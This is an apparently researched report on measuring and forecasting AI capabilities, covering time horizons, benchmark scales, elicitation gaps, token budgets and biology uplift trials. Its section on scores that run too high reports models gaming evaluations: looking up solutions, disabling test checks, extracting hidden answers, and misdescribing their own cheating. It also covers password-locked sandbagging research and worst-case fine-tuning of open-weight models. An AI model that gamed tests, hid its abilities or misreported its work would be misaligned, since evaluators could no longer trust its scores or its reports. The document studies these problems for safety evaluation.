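Estimates of the doubling time have fallen since 2025. Kwa and colleagues put it at 212 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave separate figures for 2024 and 2025. METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* described the new trend as a tenfold rise each year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* updated METR's measurements again and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

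| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7.0 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, progress in 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, progress in 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, early 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

Forecasts based on the top and bottom rows diverge quickly. After two years, a model series that starts with a two-hour horizon reaches about 22 hours at the top row's rate and about 200 hours at the bottom row's.

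The recent figures are based on fewer models over a shorter time. Kwa and colleagues found that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and warned that a projection from so little data would not be robust. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For 2024's models, METR's own tasks implied a doubling every 104 days, while SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, implied one every 70. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the benchmark's labellers, who underestimated how long its easiest tasks take. That made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth since then too steep. Still, the acceleration also appears outside METR's data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models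 by trial and error. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Mythos Preview and the Astra models came later, and their results on the institute's cyber ranges suggest that the pace has since increased.

### How solid are the time horizons?

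A doubling of the time horizon means the same thing everywhere on the chart only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 26 models and 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a curve that could take any rising shape, and it predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did.

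The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, only slightly harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a modest improvement to do 30-minute tasks half the time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. Most of the models with horizons in the flat range date from the GPT-4 era, and for some of them the new estimates lie outside METR's original confidence intervals.

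Nguyen and Fithian still accept the exponential growth in METR's chart as an observed fact. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. A news report that a model's horizon has grown tenfold is much more informative if it gives the starting point.

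The human times are another weak point. A person who succeeds in one hour might have needed three on another day, and METR's estimates for tasks without good human times are rougher still. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

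The trend holds because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data could not rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have.

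Rapid growth also limits how far an error in the estimated level shifts a forecast date. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, models would reach a task-length threshold more than eight months earlier or later than forecast. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the difference is a little over four months.

### Scales that join many benchmarks

Measuring time horizons requires human timings, which are expensive to collect. Ho and colleagues instead combined 1,324 published scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on every benchmark, but there was enough overlap to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method works like chess ratings, which can compare two players who have never played each other by using their results against shared opponents.

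The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but that doesn't make GPT-5 66% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Differences between scores can be compared. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between them. But even these differences only describe how models do on these 38 tests, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

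The combined scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, with 0.19 units corresponding to one doubling of the horizon. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, or almost three doublings. Going from 40% to 90% on any test takes 2.6 units divided by the test's slope *α*. At 0.55 units a year, that is almost five years on a test with a slope of 1, and less than one year on a test with a slope of 5.

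The scale can also help researchers notice when the pace of progress changes, though false alarms are common. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their detector also found an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because models trained to reason at length before answering came out soon afterwards.

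A single number doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, and a danger threshold usually concerns a particular strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a visual geography test. A biosecurity team can learn from a general index that a new model is a large step up, but not whether it is any better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

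### What a straight line on a logarithmic chart allows

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so a straight line means that the quantity was multiplied by the same factor in each period. METR's past horizons fit this exponential pattern well. In METR's comparison, an exponential trend fitted them much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The line suggests that if whatever drove the growth continues, the next few doublings on similar tasks should take about as long as the last few. It doesn't show whether those drivers will continue. Slower growth in computing power could flatten the line, and AI systems that speed up AI research could steepen it. METR has already estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own benchmark index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The data also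 can't show where growth will level off, if it does, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR notes that fitting a full S-curve to the early part alone gives very different end points for tiny differences in the data.

Extending the line past the longest tasks requires a further assumption, because nobody has measured how hard longer tasks are for models. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again or steepen for tasks longer than a day. If it flattens, horizons could grow quickly from days to weeks with little improvement in the model.

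The line is also based on a particular kind of work, since METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of real-world messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional kind lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. But models improved at a similar rate on messier tasks, so messiness seemed to lower the line without making it less steep.

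Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that models' time horizons are both shorter and slower to grow on real work. He compared projected horizons with the results OpenAI and Google have published for their models on internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His projections come from a combined capability index converted into METR's units, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections from June to October 2026, and if that continued, the delay would keep growing. This trend covers only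 five months at one company, compared with seven years of METR's data, but the tasks are much closer to the work that a threshold on automated AI research is meant to cover.

### When a test saturates

A test *saturates* when the best models can do nearly everything on it, so good models and much better ones get the same score. The bottom of the scale has the same problem, since a score of 0% can come from a model that almost succeeded or from one that was far from succeeding. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of Ho and colleagues' work, observes that models now improve so fast that they spend only a short time in the middle of the scale, where scores can distinguish them.

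Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but measuring them requires tasks long enough for models to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people 8 hours or less. Even the larger set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

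METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had shown the problem a few months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR found that leaving out its public tasks reduced the model's estimated horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR also counted the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length, where there were hardly any tasks to constrain it.

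The usual remedy is a harder test. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Models are back at the bottom of the scale on some of these tasks, which leaves forecasters no trend to extrapolate. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful.

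Replacing a test also interrupts the record of scores over time. A model that scored 95% on the old version may score 10% on the new one, and a reader who sees only the second score could find it reassuring. If the developer also runs its previous model on the new test, readers can at least see whether scores are rising or falling, and how fast.

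## How far can a reported score lie from what the model can do?

Forecasts start from a reported score, which depends on how testers ran the model as well as on the model itself. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark rose from 42% to 78% to 95% within about two weeks because researchers changed the software around the model and corrected the grading.

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The *elicitation gap* is how much higher the model would have scored with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the elicitation. The elicitation gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites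 research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by the same amount as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have.

### Where the gap comes from

The Opus 4.5 case is mostly about agent software (often called a scaffold), the program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. In the benchmark, CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce some of the findings. The researchers who run it had tested every model with their own program, CORE-Agent. They describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* how an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then tried Anthropic's program, Claude Code.

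| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the model it replaced when run with CORE-Agent, but it was far ahead with Claude Code. Higher spending doesn't explain the better score. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the run that scored 78% cost $87, while the two that scored 42% cost $153 and $169.

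Specialised software doesn't always help. METR (2026) also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on METR's time-horizon tasks and compared it with a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR resampled the data, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other program in only 14.5% of samples. How much specialised software helps therefore seems to depend on how badly the original software suited the model, and METR's suited these models well enough.

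Missing tools can hide an ability almost completely. In the buffer overflow result mentioned earlier, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt when Google's Project Naptime gave it a debugger, a Python interpreter and a way to browse the code. The best previous score on those tasks was 5%.

Refusals lower scores too, if testers count them as wrong answers. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) records them separately. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 got 1,015 right and 36 wrong, and refused the other 222. That is 79.7% of all the questions, or 96.6% of the ones it answered. Nobody knows how the model would have done on the questions it refused, so its score on the whole test could have been anywhere from 79.7%, if it had got them all wrong, to 97.2%,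 if it had got them all right. The upper end is more likely, since three other models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

The same study measured the effect of a changed prompt. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, the original prompt described Fable 5 as a clinical decision support system, and the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. With a plainer prompt, it answered 104 of the refused cases and ranked the right disease first in 41 of them. Adding these to the four it had already got right raises its score from 0.4% to 4%, still well below the 27% scored by Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that refused nothing.

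How to count refusals depends on the question. If the threshold concerns what a model can do, testers need a version without the safeguards, because an attacker may find a way around them. If the question is how much a member of the public can get from the released product, the refusals belong in the score. Independent testers have handled refusals differently in scores that all appeared as results for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure and another that included answers from Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic uses as a fallback. Artificial Analysis published only scores of the second kind.

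Formatting and grading errors can turn correct answers into failures. In METR's comparison, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs. On CORE-Bench, the automatic grader penalised tiny rounding differences and valid readings of ambiguous questions. Correcting eight tasks by hand, and dropping one that had become impossible, raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Strict grading lowers the scores of the strongest models most. When the researchers built the benchmark, the best models scored around 20%, so hardly any got far enough to expose these errors.

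Finally, most tests don't change the model's weights, but a determined user might. *Fine-tuning* is extra training on examples of a particular kind of task, and anyone with enough skill and hardware can do it to a model whose weights are public. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model did not reach High either. This is much better evidence that a model is below a threshold than an ordinary test score, though someone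 could still find a better way to train it.

### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Testers rarely know a model's full ability, so they can't tell how much of it they have brought out. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues avoided this problem by training language models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the hidden ability without it. Some models had an ordinary password lock, while others had a tougher one based on *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing.

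The researchers tried prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs to influence its behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the tougher lock. Combining techniques also helped.

A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a good prompt only has to change one choice. A working program requires many choices in sequence, and the lock can spoil any of them. Fine-tuning can remove the lock by changing the weights that contain it, while a prompt has to work around it. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

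The researchers installed the locks in this experiment, and an ability that testers have failed to bring out may be easier or harder to recover than a locked one. The experiment is still a reason to distrust a low score on a long task when the testers used only prompts. A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Scores and computing budgets

The computing budget is the best-measured source of the gap. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, and they record a failure if it runs out. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger budgets than published tests normally allow and recorded how scores rose as the models used more tokens.

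| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | one or two of six |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | all six |
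| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | none of six |
| AISI's hacking tasks | – | 50M | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | – | 100M | – | three of five |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet extra tokens barely raised performance. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

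A model counts as "still improving" here if it gains at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough. Curves can also level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale, where there was little left to gain.

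The largest effects are in hacking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% among models released up to February 2026, and the gains did not level off. The operator needed no particular skill to get this improvement. No model finished the scenario The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

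AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score on its stand-alone hacking tasks. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. That gain is a little over five points per doubling. Each doubling also doubles the cost, so the score can keep rising well beyond the budget at which most testers stop.

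A larger token budget also lengthens measured time horizons. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI chose the 2.5-million limit to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded too often for their horizons to be calculated.

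Trends also depend on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's growth trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were four months at the smaller budget, it would be two and a half months at the larger one.

Researchers disagree about why newer models gain more from larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that on every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models' scores rose faster once the models had begun to succeed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in the gain per token, only that newer models could use larger budgets. Either way, a budget large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

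### Errors in the other direction

Scores can also be too high. If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the answers, in which case its score is poor evidence of how well it would do on new problems. The main way to prevent this is to use new or private questions. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols for this reason, and CORE-Bench kept back a second set of papers to use once a model passed 80%.

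A model can also find the answer during the test, even when the test is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records and found that GPT-5 had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles in three cases. It also found models that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. For example, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software tasks by disabling checks in the code or writing special cases for the tests. This inflated its score by only one percentage point, and CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks.

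It mattered far more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
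| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this can understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement largely because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

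Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but manual review can't rule this out.

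Generous grading has the same effect. The CORE-Bench team says another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successes. Software tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that its benchmark, which combines such tests with other checks, wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro.

Some tests are designed to score models generously. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a question and gave full credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added about 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it. The larger gain is realistic only for users who can check each answer quickly, as hackers often can and novice biologists usually can't.

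Test tasks are also usually cleaner than real work. CORE-Bench leaves out papers whose code takes more than 45 minutes to run, and it tests particular results instead of a whole paper. AISI's cyber ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. A model may earn its score on tasks like these legitimately and still fail at real work.

A reader can treat a score as a lower or upper bound on what a model can do only if the report shows why. AISI says that a score is a lower bound if it was still rising when testing stopped. That holds only if the successes were genuine, and only for tasks like those in the test. To treat a score as an upper bound, a reader would need evidence that stronger elicitation had stopped raising the score, including fine-tuning if an attacker could fine-tune the model.

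### Setting a safety margin

The gap matters most when a score is just below a threshold. Suppose a developer has announced that any score under 50% on a hacking test will be a *rule-out result*, meaning strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a new model scores 40% but better elicitation would raise that to 55%, the test doesn't rule out the capability. The same 15 points wouldn't change the conclusion for a model that scored 20%, which would still be well below the threshold at 35%, or for one that scored 60%, which was already above it.

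Scores also vary by chance. If the test has 100 tasks and the model tries each one once, a score of 40% is compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 50%. The developer needs a margin that covers both this uncertainty and the elicitation gap.

The gap to allow for depends on who might misuse the model. AISI points out that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of scaling its elicitation effort to match the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this point and asked it to specify what resources it assumes those attackers have.

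Part of the margin can be calculated from a stated budget. Suppose the score on the hacking test rises by five points with each doubling of the token budget, about the rate in AISI's example. If attackers could afford eight times as many tokens as the testers used, those three doublings would add 15 points. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, the attackers would spend about $80 an attempt. A developer who can't afford to run the whole test at that budget can run a sample of the tasks and see how much the score rises. Better software or fine-tuning could raise it further, so the developer should try those on the sample too.

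A margin measured in points at one score doesn't carry over to another, because scores follow an S-curve as models improve. Going from 40% to 55% multiplies the odds of success by 1.8, and the same improvement would take a model from 5% to only 9%. A developer who measured a four-point gap when models scored 5%, and kept that margin, would estimate 44% for a model that scores 40% but can reach 55%, and could wrongly clear it.

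The margin should also cover progress until the next test. In late 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If horizons double every 4.4 months, as they did in 2025, six months of progress raises the central estimate to about 7 hours and the upper one to about 15. Three months after its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put Opus 4.6, from a different developer, at about 12 hours. By then, a margin based on the central estimate would have been too small for the industry as a whole, but one based on the upper estimate would still have been large enough.

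A carefully measured margin may not hold for the next model. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, so a developer could reasonably have decided that CORE-Agent scores needed no margin. With Opus 4.5, that decision would have understated the model's score by 36 points, before any correction for grading. Developers therefore need to measure the gap again for each new model and each major update to an existing one.

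## Do high biology scores mean that novices can do more?

By mid-2025, AI models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. That summer, 77 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory with help from those models, while 76 others had only the internet. Four of the novices with models finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without. Forecasters had expected the models to more than double the completion rate.

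### From test questions to written plans

*Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had. A question-and-answer test can't measure it, because the model answers alone. Developers still rely heavily on these tests, since a computer can grade them and anyone can compare the scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these tests made up around 40% of the biology evaluations in Anthropic's model reports, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

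In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, either with models or with only the internet. The novices with models did better, and on some tasks they beat experts. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, reports that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which means the novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong.

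Written plans are closer to real work than test scores are. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a study of a more specific task, writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone.

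*AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, an article on the news site Transformer, called this "almost five times more likely". That is nearly right only if very few people succeed without a model. If 2% succeed without one, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the share to 9%, or 4.4 times as many. If 10% do, the share rises to 34%, and if half do, it rises to 82%, or only 1.6 times as many.

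### The laboratory trial

A feasible written protocol does not show that a novice can carry it out. Before 2026, the few studies that had novices try were short or had no more than ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, volunteers attempted one protocol using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which ran in summer 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology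 questions. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it.

The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling two rings of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The study also included a preliminary task on measuring small volumes of liquid and a final one on measuring RNA. The graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

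| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | – |

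The interval in the first row runs from about a quarter as many completions to 2.6 times as many, so the trial can't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either group expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the model group finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

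The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If the models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for writing protocols in the AI Security Institute's study, about 25% of the model group would have finished. That is 3.8 times the rate without models, well outside the interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that much of the gain in writing a protocol can disappear before anyone finishes the product.

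The models looked more helpful when partial progress was counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning. A person who gives up on a task early also misses every later step in it, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, the models seem to have helped people get started, and those who used them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

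The cell culture result also shows why a trial needs a comparison group. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices with access to models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, but in the 2025 trial more than two-thirds of the novices with models succeeded at it, as did more than half of those without models.

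### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the result was *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text can't easily convey. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge fully explained the result, better models would make little difference until they could teach hands-on skills.

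The transcripts point to another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the cloning task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection before doing any laboratory work. A model should be able to help with this step, because it involves comparing sequences on a screen.

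Laboratory work caused fewer of the failures on this task than the original count suggested. In that count, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so nearly all the failures seemed to come from the laboratory work. According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

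| Stage of the cloning task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right DNA | 56 (requested it) | 33 (used it in their last attempt) |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right DNA, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 failed despite having the right materials and method, so practical skill was also an obstacle.

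These models had done well on tests of the same subject, and Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their scores on cloning questions, ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. A model can answer an expert's well-phrased question about cloning and still mislead a novice who leaves out much of the relevant information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

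### Why the result doesn't carry over to newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held participants back. In the recount, 55% of the 60 people who requested materials used the right DNA, 88% of those used a suitable method, and 41% of those succeeded, which is 20% of the 60. If better advice raised the first two figures to 95% each and people were no better in the laboratory, 37% would succeed. This assumes that the extra people who got that far would be as skilled as the 29 who did in 2025.

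A trial's result also depends on how well people use the models. The participants had four hours of training in prompting, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Using the models more didn't predict success at cell culture, so more use alone may not help. But people who have learned to give a model the right information and check its answers might do better with the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

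A null result for mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about models released a year later, especially when the old models failed at something the new ones can do. The available models changed even during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5, which came out about six weeks after the trial began, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available in the trial's last week.

### Known weapons and novel ones

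The trial concerned novices following an established procedure. Experts trying to develop something new need a different kind of help, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, defines them as follows:

- *CB-1* (known weapons). The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
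- *CB-2* (novel weapons). The model can take the place of the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, and that it applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. The 2025 trial doesn't contradict that decision, because it tested much older models and was too small to rule out a moderate effect even in those.

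The test scores alone would not have led to this placement. For each test, Anthropic names a result that it would consider notable.

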